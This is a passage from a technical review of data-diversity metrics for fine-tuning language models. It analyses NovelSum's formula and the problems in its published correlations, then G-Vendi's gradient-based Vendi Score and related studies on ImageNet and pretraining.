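Yang and colleagues say the lexical measures fail because nearly all instruction data has a wide vocabulary, so good and bad datasets get similar scores. When the scores do differ, they often rank the datasets in the wrong order. The sets made from a single repeated example had the highest average vocd-D, 121 against 97 for random selection. The Farthest sets had the lowest, 68, but produced models about as good as random selection did.

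Both measures average the variety within each example, so the result is little evidence about lexical measures that count words across a whole dataset. One of those, the entropy of the words in the responses, did much better in *From Macro to Micro* (2025), where its correlation with performance was 0.58. The whole gap between −0.27 and, for example, 0.83 for cluster inertia is also hard to attribute to the hidden states, because the formula changed along with the representation.

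Facility location and partition entropy measure how well a dataset represents the pool. According to Yang and colleagues, both metrics underrate datasets whose examples are far apart. For example, on LLaMA, the Farthest sets had a partition entropy of 6.52, almost the same as the 6.50 for sets with just 100 distinct examples, but models trained on the Farthest sets scored 1.22, while those trained on the 100-example sets scored 0.05.

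The distance-based scores have nearly the opposite problem. They increase when examples are far apart, even in regions where the pool has little data, so they overrate K-center-greedy and Repr Filter and underrate K-means and QDIT. For instance, the Repr Filter sets had a higher average cosine distance than the random sets (0.703 against 0.634), but the models fine-tuned on them performed slightly worse (1.05 against 1.20).

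Redundancy also makes some scores too high and others too low. Average cosine distance was 0.634 for both the LLaMA sets with 100 distinct examples and the random sets. Nearest-neighbour distance falls to about zero when every example is copied once, even though Qwen models trained on 5,000 examples, each included twice, performed nearly as well as models trained on 10,000 different ones (0.81 against 0.87).

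Most correlations were lower for Qwen than for LLaMA, but this may have little to do with the model. The Qwen experiment left out the sets with only one or ten distinct examples, which had by far the worst results on LLaMA, and a correlation usually falls when the most extreme cases are missing. Partition entropy fits this pattern, since its Pearson correlation of 0.93 on LLaMA must be largely due to the models trained on those sets.

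Facility location's drop from 0.77 to 0.08 looks partly like a real failure, since K-center-greedy produced the best Qwen models but had the lowest facility location score of any method. But some of the reported values are hard to believe. The duplicated sets, with 1,000 or 5,000 distinct examples, scored 3.56 and 3.57 (in units of 100,000), above the 3.54 for both random selection and QDIT. Adding examples can never reduce coverage of a fixed pool, so 10,000 random examples should cover it better than 1,000, and QDIT was designed to maximise this score. The duplicated sets may have been scored against a different pool or with different settings, so the 0.08 may be too low.

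### Building NovelSum

Yang and colleagues wanted a score that reflects differences between examples, emphasises differences between close neighbours, and accounts for how crowded each region is. They define a dataset's diversity as the sum of the "novelty" of its examples.

NovelSum starts with the unweighted sum of distances from one example to all the others. To emphasise close neighbours, it ranks the other examples from nearest to farthest and divides each distance by its rank, so the nearest neighbour counts in full and the second nearest counts half. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, the ten nearest neighbours receive about 30 per cent of the total weight, compared with 0.1 per cent in an unweighted sum.

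With these weights, duplicates lower the score but don't reduce it to zero. If 100 examples each appear 100 times, the 99 nearest neighbours of any example are its own copies, at distance zero, and they carry 53 per cent of the weight. On LLaMA, NovelSum fell from 0.675 for random sets to 0.461 for sets duplicated this way. It fell by less than half because near neighbours contribute short distances anyway. With 5,000 distinct examples, it fell only to 0.656.

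The second change replaces the ordinary distance $d$ with a density-aware distance. Yang and colleagues argue that fields such as mathematics and code pack a lot of information into a small part of the space. Two coding problems can have very similar vectors and still teach a model different things, so a small distance between them should count for more. The density factor for an example $x_j$ is

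$$\sigma(x_j)=\frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{10}d(x_j,N_k(x_j))},$$

where $N_k(x_j)$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole pool rather than in the selected dataset. In a crowded region those neighbours are close, so the factor is large. (The text of the paper speaks of the average distance, while the formula uses the sum. The two differ by a constant factor of ten, which changes no ranking.)

Putting the two parts together gives

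$$\mathrm{NovelSum}(X)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\Big)^{\alpha}\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\,d(x_i,x_j),$$

where $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of $x_j$ among the neighbours of $x_i$. The exponents control how strongly rank and density count. Yang and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, which means that the score uses the square root of the density factor. The density-aware distance isn't symmetric, because the factor always belongs to the second example. A step from a sparse region into a crowded one is longer than the step back.

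### Three points by hand

Suppose that examples lie on a line and that the pool has a crowded region with $\sigma=1$ and a sparse one with $\sigma=1/4$. NovelSum weights the distance to an example by $\sqrt{\sigma}$, so distances to examples in the crowded region count in full and distances to those in the sparse region count half.

Dataset 1 has examples P at 0 and Q at 2, both in the crowded region, and R at 10 in the sparse region. The novelty of each is the density-aware distance to its nearest neighbour plus half the density-aware distance to the other example:

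$$v(P)=2+\tfrac12(10\times\tfrac12)=4.5,$$
$$v(Q)=2+\tfrac12(8\times\tfrac12)=4,$$
$$v(R)=8+\tfrac12(10)=13.$$

The total is 21.5. Dataset 2 has the same positions, but the two close examples at 0 and 2 are in the sparse region and the one at 10 is in the crowded region. The novelties are now

$$1+\tfrac12(10)=6,\qquad 1+\tfrac12(8)=5,\qquad 4+\tfrac12(5)=6.5,$$

which add up to 17.5. In dataset 3, Q is replaced by an exact copy of P, so the novelties are 2.5, 2.5 and 15, and the total is 20.

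| Dataset | Plain sum of distances | With rank weights only | NovelSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: close pair in crowded region | 40 | 26 | 21.5 |
| 2: close pair in sparse region | 40 | 26 | 17.5 |
| 3: exact copies in crowded region | 40 | 25 | 20 |

A plain sum of distances gives all three datasets the same score. The rank weights lower the score of dataset 3, in which one of the three examples is a copy, and the density factor then separates datasets 1 and 2, which have identical spacing. But dataset 3 still scores higher than dataset 2, so the extra weight on crowded regions can outweigh the penalty for copying, at least in very small datasets.

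Yang and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 150 points in a plane, from which they selected 20 in three ways. Selection A was redundant, B spread its points as far apart as possible, and C balanced distance against density. The plain sum scored A and C about the same, and rank weights alone scored B above C. NovelSum gave the intended order, with C highest. This confirms that the formula works as designed, but they assumed that C is the most useful kind of diversity, and only the fine-tuning experiments can test that assumption.

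### Which parts of the formula matter

Setting an exponent to zero switches off the corresponding part of NovelSum. With both at zero, the formula reduces to the plain sum of cosine distances. Together with the ablation results, this makes it possible to see what each part contributes:

| Version | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part (plain cosine distance) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Density factor only ($\alpha=0$) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
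| Rank weights only ($\beta=0$) | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The rank weights account for most of NovelSum's gain in correlation. On their own they raise the LLaMA correlation above that of every existing score, while the density factor alone makes the LLaMA result worse and leaves Qwen unchanged. The density factor helps only once the rank weights make near neighbours dominate the sum. This may be because a long distance to an example in a crowded region is weak evidence of whether that example repeats its neighbours, so enlarging that distance mostly adds noise.

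Weighting density too heavily also lowers the average correlation, to 0.76 for LLaMA and 0.37 for Qwen at $\beta=1$. With $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.7, it stays at 0.92 or higher for LLaMA and 0.80 or higher for Qwen. The exponent on rank also works across a range of values, with correlations of at least 0.85 for both models when $\alpha$ is between 0.8 and 1.5. Using 20 neighbours instead of ten for the density factor changes nothing on LLaMA, and replacing cosine with Euclidean distance lowers the average to 0.90, almost entirely because the Spearman correlation falls.

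Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the settings will carry over to other general instruction-tuning data. It is some evidence, since the same pair of exponents worked for both students, whose hidden states are arranged quite differently (the average cosine distance in random sets was 0.63 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen). But the ablation uses the same runs as the headline correlations, and $\beta=0.5$ is also the best value tested on LLaMA. The chosen formula wasn't checked on separate datasets. The rival metrics were each tested with one setting for choices such as the number of clusters, so tuning might improve their correlations too. I expect NovelSum's lead to shrink somewhat on new data, though the result for rank weights alone suggests that it wouldn't disappear.

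### Problems in the published results

The paper's full results, which allow a rough check of the correlations, contain an inconsistency for Qwen. The Qwen model trained on ShareGPT had the highest score of any row on both benchmarks (7.91 on MT-bench and 82.4 per cent on AlpacaEval), so its summed z-score should also be the highest. But the paper lists it as 0.07, far below the 0.87 for random selection from the pool.

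Sums recomputed from the printed benchmark scores match the published figures for the duplicated sets and for all the selections from the whole pool, but not for the five single-source sets. The recomputed sums are about 1.6 for ShareGPT, −4.7 for Alpaca and −6.0 for Dolly, while the paper gives −0.38 for Alpaca and −0.49 for Dolly. The cause is unclear, but the five published sums seem to be on a different scale from the rest.

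For Qwen, NovelSum's Pearson correlation is about 0.93 with the published sums but about 0.64 with the corrected ones, using each method's average results weighted by the number of runs. The Spearman correlation falls less, from about 0.96 to 0.89. NovelSum still does better than its closest rivals, cluster inertia and partition entropy, which both have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.4 with the corrected sums. The ranking of the formulas may well stay the same, but the published correlation of 0.90 is probably too high.

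Alpaca and Dolly, the two sets from outside the pool, now dominate the Pearson correlation. Yang and colleagues assume that the single sources and the pool are of similar quality, but a model could fall this far behind because its training responses were worse rather than less diverse.

The LLaMA results are less affected. Computed from the averages in the same way, NovelSum's correlations are about 0.95 (Pearson) and 0.91 (Spearman), slightly below the published 0.98 and 0.95. Correcting the single-source sums barely changes these recomputed correlations. The paper's summary table also has a smaller error. It lists a performance of −1.35 for the sets with 100 distinct examples, but in the full results that figure belongs to the sets with 50, and the sets with 100 have 0.05.

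Some of the LLaMA performance scores are also strange. Models trained on 1,000 distinct examples, each copied ten times, scored 0.86. The score dropped to −0.23 with 2,000 distinct examples and to −0.98 with 5,000, about what a model would score with between 50 and 100. More variety and less repetition should not make a model this much worse, and Qwen's score rose from 0.37 to 0.81 between 1,000 and 5,000 distinct examples. NovelSum rises steadily over this range for both models, so its errors on these LLaMA sets are among its largest. Unstable training might explain the drop, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

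The runs also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Repeated runs of one method give very similar datasets, so the 25 Qwen runs amount to about 15 distinct cases and the 50 LLaMA runs to about 20. With 15 independent cases, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.90, and about 0.41 to 0.92 for one of 0.76. Comparisons between the scores are more precise than these intervals suggest because the scores share the same runs, but small differences in the table of correlations are still weak evidence that one score predicts better than another.

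Duplicated sets are an even larger concern for anyone choosing between realistic datasets. Excluding them, the average LLaMA results for all selections from the whole pool lie between 1.05 and 1.35, a tiny part of the range covered by the correlations, which starts at −6.36. Most of that range reflects heavy duplication, which an engineer can detect without any embedding. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) notes that correlation studies of data-quality metrics usually cover one or two datasets in a single domain. Yang and colleagues used more training sets than most such studies, but they took nearly all of them from one pool of general conversation data and measured the results on two benchmarks with the same judge.

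### The student's hidden states against other encoders

The main experiment can't show whether the student is the right model in which to measure diversity, because all ten non-lexical scores use its hidden states. An appendix to the published version addresses this for NovelSum alone. Yang and colleagues kept the formula and computed the vectors in four different models, including BERT-base, an older and much smaller encoder:

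| Student | LLaMA-3-8B vectors | LLaMA-2-7B vectors | Qwen-2.5-7B vectors | BERT-base vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

The student's own hidden states did best in both rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because diversity is then measured in the same representation space that fine-tuning uses. But the margins over other language models are small. For the Qwen student, LLaMA-2 vectors reached 0.87 and Qwen's own reached 0.90, a difference too small to establish reliably with 25 datasets. LLaMA-2 belongs to a different model family, so most of NovelSum's predictive power in this case can't depend on information specific to the student.

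The comparison also favours the student for a reason unrelated to learning. According to the earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues also used the student's hidden states to select the data. The K-center-greedy sets for Qwen, for instance, contain examples that are far apart in Qwen's space. The datasets therefore differ most along the dimensions that the student's vectors measure, and another model's vectors may not capture some of those differences. A fairer test would select the datasets with a third model, or without an embedding model.

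BERT-base's score of 0.64 shows the clearest gap in the table, but it doesn't settle how model-internal diversity compares with external embeddings. Unlike modern embedding models, BERT-base had no similarity training. It is also far smaller than the other three models, and exponents that suit the hidden states of large language models may not suit its vectors. When LLaMA was the student, BERT-base reached 0.90 with the NovelSum formula, higher than any existing formula reached with LLaMA's own hidden states, so the choice of formula mattered more there than the choice of model. Yang and colleagues recommend that practitioners consider language models fine-tuned as embedding models, which they think might improve the results further, but they did not test any.

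## G-Vendi: gradient diversity and results on unseen reasoning benchmarks

The NovelSum experiment compared many formulas, nearly all computed from the student's hidden states. Jung and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) instead applied one formula, the Vendi Score, to both loss gradients and external embeddings, and checked which version better predicted results on reasoning tests. They call the gradient version G-Vendi. The study involved more than 300 fine-tuned models. Its tests have fixed answers, so a judge's preference for long responses can't affect the results.

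### Why compare gradients

Training on one example changes a model's weights slightly, which also changes how well the model does on other examples. Let $\ell(w,z)$ be the loss on example $z$ of a model with weights $w$. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to $w'=w-\eta\nabla\ell(w,z)$. If the step is small, the loss on another example $z'$ changes almost linearly:

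$$\ell(w',z')\approx\ell(w,z')+\nabla\ell(w,z')\cdot(w'-w).$$

Substituting the weight change gives

$$\ell(w,z')-\ell(w',z')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(w,z')\cdot\nabla\ell(w,z).$$

The left side is how much training on $z$ reduces the loss on $z'$, and the right side is the dot product of the two gradients times the step size. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.01 and the test example has gradient (1, 2). A training example with gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 4 and lowers the test loss by about 0.04. A gradient of (2, −1) gives 0 and makes no difference, and a gradient of (−1, −2) gives −5 and raises the loss by about 0.05.

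Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this approximation to find the training examples that most influenced a given prediction. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual training steps had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent, and other optimisers update the weights differently. It also covers only one step, so for a whole training run they add up the dot products from every step that used the example, each computed with the weights at that step. G-Vendi is much cruder because it takes all its gradients from one fixed model that never trains on the dataset.

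Someone who knows the test problems can look for training examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the test problems, as Xia and colleagues did. Jung and colleagues hypothesise that, when the test problems are unknown, a dataset whose gradients point in many directions will cover more of the problems that might come up.

The formula is a good reason to compare examples by their gradients, but it doesn't imply that a wider spread of gradients produces a better model, which is an empirical question. In the linear approximation, the effects of examples add up, so the hundredth copy of an example helps as much as the first. This leaves out the diminishing returns of real training, where a model that has already learned from an example gets less out of its copies.

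### From gradients to a score

The first step is to compute the gradient of each training example in a small proxy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and rescale it to length 1. For an example with input $x$ and output $y$, this gives

$$g(x,y)=\frac{-\nabla\log P(y\mid x)}{\lVert\nabla\log P(y\mid x)\rVert},$$

where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the proxy assigns to the output. Wang and colleagues had normalised their gradients too, but G-Vendi doesn't need their added LoRA matrices.

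Each gradient has about half a billion numbers, one per weight. The second step compresses it to 1,024 numbers by random projection. Each new number is the sum of all the old ones, after each old one is given a random plus or minus sign. Two gradients with a similarity of 0 before projection typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0 afterward.

The projection also multiplies squared lengths by about 1,024, so the vectors must be rescaled for the eigenvalues to add up to 1. The published formula for G-Vendi omits this step, but the reported scores would be practically zero without it. *Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which uses G-Vendi to select pretraining text, explicitly includes the rescaling.

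The last step is to take the Vendi Score of the compressed gradients. If $G$ is a table with one row per example and 1,024 columns, the similarity table is $GG^{\top}/n$. With 100,000 examples it has ten billion entries, and finding its eigenvalues directly takes on the order of $n^3=10^{15}$ operations. Fortunately, the much smaller table $G^{\top}G/n$, which has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. To see why, suppose that $v$ is an eigenvector of $G^{\top}G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Multiplying both sides of $G^{\top}Gv=\lambda v$ by $G$ gives

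$$GG^{\top}(Gv)=\lambda\,(Gv),$$

so $Gv$ is an eigenvector of the large table with the same eigenvalue.

For instance, three examples might have the two-dimensional gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The large table then has three rows, and its eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The small one has 2/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so those are its eigenvalues. Both tables give a Vendi Score of 1.89, a little under two effective examples.

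Building the small table takes about $d^2n$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of examples. For 100,000 examples that is about $10^{11}$, roughly ten thousand times fewer than the direct method requires. This count grows in proportion to $n$, so scoring millions of examples is feasible.

This shortcut also limits the score to 1,024, however large or varied the dataset. The small table has only 1,024 eigenvalues, and entropy is highest when they are all equal, which gives a score of exactly 1,024. Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as unbounded, but that is true only of the general Vendi Score, which has no fixed limit as a dataset grows, and not of a version computed from gradients with 1,024 dimensions.

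The ceiling probably matters little for the maths datasets below, which score between about 50 and 105, but it could matter for larger and more varied collections. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a random sample of 500,000 web documents scored 315, and a sample chosen to maximise the score reached about 804. To check whether 1,024 dimensions are enough for choosing data, they selected half of 200,000 documents using 1,024 dimensions and again using 17,920. The two selections shared 95.5 per cent of their documents.

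Most of the remaining time goes to computing the gradients, since each example needs a backward pass through the proxy as well as a forward one. Lee and colleagues save time by using only the last few layers. In a test on 100 samples with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, similarities computed from the last three layers had an average rank correlation of 0.92 with those from the full gradient, compared with 0.26 for the last two layers.

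### Three hundred subsets from two pools

Jung and colleagues studied maths problem solving and natural language inference, in which a model reads two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

For each task, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated a pool of 1.5 million examples. Each prompt contained five random examples from existing datasets (GSM8K and MATH for maths, WANLI for inference) and an instruction to write a new one. For maths, the model wrote the problem first and solved it in a second step. Using the same generator and procedure throughout was meant to keep quality roughly constant across the subsets.

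They then drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes: 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples for maths, and 10,000 or 50,000 for inference. Random subsets of a large pool all have nearly the same diversity, so they used four methods to spread the scores out:

- drawing examples at random;
- sorting the pool into clusters and taking equal numbers from each, which raises diversity;
- starting with a few examples and repeatedly adding others that closely resemble one already chosen, which lowers it;
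- mixing subsets made in the other ways.

They ran the clustering and the similarity search on gradients for some subsets and on embeddings for others, although the paper doesn't give the proportions. The subsets therefore vary along both of the representations being compared, which makes the comparison fairer than in the NovelSum study, where the selection used the student's own hidden states.

The student models were Llama-3.2-1B for maths and DeBERTa-v3-large for natural language inference. DeBERTa is a text encoder that learns to choose one of three labels, so the inference experiments only loosely resemble instruction tuning. The maths experiments are closer to it because a language model learns to write out solutions.

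Each student took seven benchmarks from outside the datasets that seeded the pool. The maths benchmarks ranged from elementary problems to college mathematics and SAT questions. To combine them, Jung and colleagues divided the student's accuracy on each benchmark by that of a reference model, which was the same base model trained on the whole pool:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(M)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_i(M)}{\mathrm{Acc}_i(M_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

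This gives hard benchmarks more weight than a plain average would. Losing three percentage points lowers the score by 0.04 on a benchmark where the reference model gets 75 per cent, and by 0.2 on one where it gets 15 per cent.

One of the seven maths benchmarks, GSM-IC, is only partly unseen, because it consists of GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added, and GSM8K helped seed the pool.

### The same formula with two representations

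The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and performance. The first two columns cover the unseen benchmarks. The last column covers the maths students' results on the GSM8K and MATH test sets, labelled "Math ID" (for in-distribution) in the paper.

| Score | Maths, unseen | Inference, unseen | Maths, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.780 |
| Skill-set entropy | 0.812 | – | 0.695 |
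| Embedding Vendi | 0.754 | 0.841 | 0.614 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.751 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| Two-word entropy | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.548 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 | −0.341 |

All the maths figures are for subsets of 100,000 examples. The paper gives the same size for the inference figures, but these presumably come from subsets of 50,000 examples, the largest it used for inference.

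The most important comparison here is between G-Vendi and Embedding Vendi, because both apply the Vendi Score to the same subsets and differ only in the representation. G-Vendi did better on both tasks, by 0.145 on maths and 0.052 on inference. The embeddings came from gte-Qwen-7B-Instruct, a strong embedding model 14 times the size of the gradient proxy. The comparison is therefore a much better test of external embeddings than those in earlier studies, which used MPNet without the responses and the old encoder BERT-base. The embeddings presumably cover the solutions as well as the problems, since Jung and colleagues define a sample as the input together with the output.

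The paper doesn't report the number of subsets for each task and size, but 300 subsets over five combinations is an average of 60. With 60 subsets, the usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals on maths of about 0.84 to 0.94 for G-Vendi and 0.62 to 0.85 for Embedding Vendi. On inference the intervals overlap a good deal, at 0.83 to 0.94 for G-Vendi and 0.75 to 0.90 for Embedding Vendi. G-Vendi's lead there is fairly weak evidence on its own, even allowing for both scores using the same subsets.

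Changing the formula made much less difference than changing the representation. On maths, the Vendi Score of embeddings and their average pairwise distance had almost identical correlations. The comparison covered only two formulas, though, and neither emphasises close neighbours, the feature that helped most in NovelSum.

Two-word entropy measures how evenly a dataset spreads over the pairs of adjacent words it contains. On maths it did almost as well as the embeddings. It reflects repetition between examples, unlike the type-token ratio, which did badly in the NovelSum study.

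Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is a useful contrast. Jung and colleagues computed it with the same small proxy as the gradients, but its correlation was negative on maths and positive on inference. Taking a score from inside a language model clearly isn't enough to make it a good predictor. (Average perplexity is also not really a diversity score, since a dataset of copies can have any value.)

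Skill-set entropy came second on maths. It is the entropy of labels that a language model assigns to each problem for the skills needed to solve it, using a list that GPT-4 had extracted from GSM8K and MATH. It beat embeddings without using gradients or hidden states. This suggests that much of the advantage of gradients on maths comes from reflecting how a problem is solved, which other methods can partly capture. But the labelling needs a large model and a task-specific list of skills, and Jung and colleagues had no such list for inference.

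Performance rose almost log-linearly with G-Vendi, so each doubling of the score added roughly the same amount. The best-fitting trendline explained 82 per cent of the variation in maths performance, compared with 66 per cent for Embedding Vendi. As in the NovelSum study, deliberately redundant subsets probably account for part of this.

### Two datasets on which the scores disagree

To find out what separates the two versions, Jung and colleagues generated two more collections of 100,000 maths problems each. Every prompt combined seed problems, which served as examples, with a persona, a short description of a person the new problem should suit. *DiverseReason* used 10,000 seed problems but only 100 personas, so it should contain many kinds of reasoning in a narrow range of stories. *DiversePersona* used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so it should show the reverse.

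The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. Performance is relative to the reference model, in per cent.

| Dataset | Size | Performance, unseen | G-Vendi | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.8 (3.5) | 63.2 (1.1) | 22.0 (0.9) |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.2 (8.0) | 51.9 (1.2) | 24.5 (0.5) |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.5 (2.6) | 103.6 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.5) |
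| DiversePersona | 50,000 | 42.1 (6.9) | 87.9 (1.2) | 31.2 (0.6) |

At both sizes, the students trained on DiverseReason did much better than those trained on DiversePersona, and DiverseReason's G-Vendi was clearly higher. At 10,000 examples, Embedding Vendi was higher for DiversePersona by a margin well outside the noise, so it ranked the datasets in the wrong order. At 50,000, DiversePersona's lead was only 0.37, which is less than either standard deviation and too small to separate the datasets.

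This is stronger evidence than another correlation would be, because the experimenters changed the data in a known way and the two scores predicted different results. Adding personas to prompts is a common way to make synthetic data more varied, and here anyone choosing by an embedding-based score would have picked the dataset with more personas over the one that worked better.

The experiment still makes only one comparison, which Jung and colleagues designed with this weakness of embeddings in mind. The number of seed problems may also have affected more than the variety of reasoning, because a hundred seeds might happen to be unusually easy or lack whole areas of mathematics that appear in the benchmarks.

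The table also shows that G-Vendi scores aren't comparable between datasets of different sizes. DiversePersona with 50,000 examples has a higher G-Vendi than DiverseReason with 10,000 (87.9 against 63.2), but student models trained on it did much worse (42.1 against 54.8). The score tends to rise as a dataset grows, even when the new examples are of little use. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) similarly found that the Vendi Score, computed on gradients from an image classifier, ranked datasets almost entirely by size.

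### Reasoning or wording?

Jung and colleagues suggest that gradients reflect the reasoning in an example, while embeddings reflect its theme and vocabulary. Besides the Pokémon and lemon problems described earlier, they found clusters in gradient space whose problems are of the same type, such as working out someone's current age from a ratio of ages a few years later.

The same examples also fit a less favourable explanation, which is that the gradients reflect similar wording. The gradient depends on the probability of the response, so two responses with similar wording should have similar gradients even if the problems differ. In all three of the paper's maths examples, the solution to the nearest problem in gradient space begins much like the original solution. The Pokémon and lemon solutions open with almost the same sentence about starting from the given information. In the second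 pair, both solutions restate a given quantity and then introduce a calculation, and in the third, both begin by choosing a letter for an unknown amount. The solutions to the nearest problems in embedding space begin differently.

Wording and reasoning are hard to separate, since a language model that recognises a familiar kind of problem tends to start its solution in a familiar way. Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as prioritising the diversity of "solution templates", which could refer to wording or to reasoning. One could test whether wording matters by having a model rewrite every solution in a uniform style and checking whether the correlation still holds.

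A similar problem may affect inference, where the response is only a label. The paper shows three examples from each of four inference clusters, and all twelve are labeled "entailment". If gradients group examples partly by label, a subset with low G-Vendi may contain too many examples of one label, which would harm a classifier in a way unrelated to reasoning. An embedding of the two texts would reflect this imbalance much less. This is only a possibility, because the published examples are few and were chosen for being easy to interpret.

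### Whether the gradients must come from the student

G-Vendi predicted performance well even though its gradients came from a Qwen model and the students were Llama and DeBERTa models. The student's own gradients might still work better. Jung and colleagues tested something close to this on maths subsets of 10,000 examples, again with Llama-3.2-1B as the student.

| Proxy model | Relation to the student | Spearman correlation with performance |
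|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | same base model, instruction-tuned | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | other family, instruction-tuned | 0.898 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | other family, not instruction-tuned | 0.772 |

The proxy from the student's family did best, and Jung and colleagues suggest this is because it shares the student's base model. But its lead of 0.011 is far too small to count as evidence with this many subsets. The Llama proxy also has about twice as many weights as the Qwen one, which might help.

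Instruction tuning made a bigger difference. Without it, the Qwen proxy's correlation fell by 0.126, almost as much as the gap between G-Vendi and Embedding Vendi on the larger maths subsets. Choosing the wrong proxy may therefore cancel most of the advantage of gradients. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but a model without instruction tuning may first have to learn the general format of a worked solution. That would add a similar component to every gradient and hide the differences between problems.

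None of the three proxies is the student itself. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is a relative of the student that has already been instruction-tuned. If the Qwen result carries over to Llama, gradients from the student before fine-tuning would do worse than gradients from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

The Llama proxy did just as well as the main Qwen proxy on the same Qwen-generated data, so G-Vendi's success doesn't depend on the proxy and the data coming from the same model family.

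Jung and colleagues also fine-tuned three different student models, including the larger Llama-3.1-8B, on five randomly chosen maths subsets of 10,000 examples each. Subsets with higher G-Vendi gave better results for each student, and for Llama-3.1-8B the accuracy differed by up to 25.4 per cent between subsets. Five subsets are too few to estimate a correlation, but a random ordering would match their order by accuracy only once in 120 tries. The consistent pattern is therefore reasonable evidence that G-Vendi works for students of different sizes and families.

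This agrees with the NovelSum results, where vectors from another language model predicted performance almost as well as the student's own. In both studies, a model other than the student could supply most of the useful information.

### Size matters more on familiar problems

Every score predicted results less well on GSM8K and MATH, the datasets that had seeded the pool, than on the unseen benchmarks (last column of the main table). G-Vendi's correlation fell from 0.899 to 0.780, and Embedding Vendi's fell from 0.754 to 0.614. The gap between them stayed about the same, so the advantage of gradients doesn't depend on the benchmark being unseen, even though diversity matters more on unseen benchmarks.

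For subsets of 100,000 examples, a G-Vendi score below about 40 clearly harmed in-distribution results. Above that level, more diversity didn't reliably help, and the number of examples mattered more. Diverse subsets of 10,000 rarely matched subsets of 50,000. On the unseen benchmarks, however, diverse subsets of 10,000 often beat less diverse subsets of 100,000.

A plausible explanation is that the pool resembles the familiar tests, so any reasonably varied subset contains the right kinds of problem, and the student model improves mainly by training on more of them. Unfamiliar tests may require a method that a narrow subset lacks, and training on more examples of other methods doesn't help.

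The finding that 10,000 examples can beat 100,000 applies to very repetitive data. The less diverse large subsets were built by adding examples similar to ones already present, which nobody would do in practice. Larger subsets also generally did better on the unseen benchmarks, so the finding doesn't mean that one could discard nine tenths of an ordinary dataset without hurting performance.

All of these correlations also come from data from a single source. Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi alone can't rank datasets produced in different ways, because the correlation appears only when quality is held constant.

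### Scores higher than any in the experiment

Jung and colleagues deliberately didn't search for the subsets with the highest or lowest diversity, so the correlation of 0.9 applies to a limited range of diversity. Bilmes and colleagues tested what happens outside that range. They developed a much faster way to maximise the Vendi Score directly and used it to choose subsets of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images. They trained an image classifier on each subset, keeping the subset size and training budget fixed.

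Accuracy rose with the Vendi Score when scores were moderate, as in the study of maths and inference. Among the subsets with the highest scores, higher scores went with lower accuracy. One likely reason is that the most spread-out gradients come from atypical images, and a classifier trained mostly on these learns little about ordinary ones.

Facility location, computed from the same gradients, predicted accuracy well across the whole range, which is consistent with its low sensitivity to outliers. But it was among the weaker formulas in the NovelSum study, so a formula that works well for one kind of data and representation may work poorly for another.

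The ImageNet result doesn't apply directly to instruction tuning, because an image classifier learns one fixed set of categories, while a language model being fine-tuned already has most of the relevant knowledge. Bilmes and colleagues also used gradients from only the last layer. They say this exactly follows the earlier study by Jung and colleagues, but that study defines G-Vendi using the gradient for all the weights. The difference could be large, because gradients from the last two layers of the Qwen proxy poorly reproduced the similarities from its full gradient.

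Lee and colleagues tested G-Vendi in language-model pretraining rather than instruction tuning. They chose half of a large text collection to maximise G-Vendi and trained a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The model's average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 52.9 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent when the data were selected at random. With another collection, the scores were 45.6 and 45.1 per cent.

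These gains are small compared with the changes on individual benchmarks. With the second collection, scores rose by 6.9 points on one benchmark and fell by 6.6 on another, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The selected texts were also longer than the random ones, averaging 1,482 tokens compared with 1,230. The reversal seen with images didn't appear at these very high scores, but the gains were too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

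## Token variety in responses: evidence that lexical measures can work

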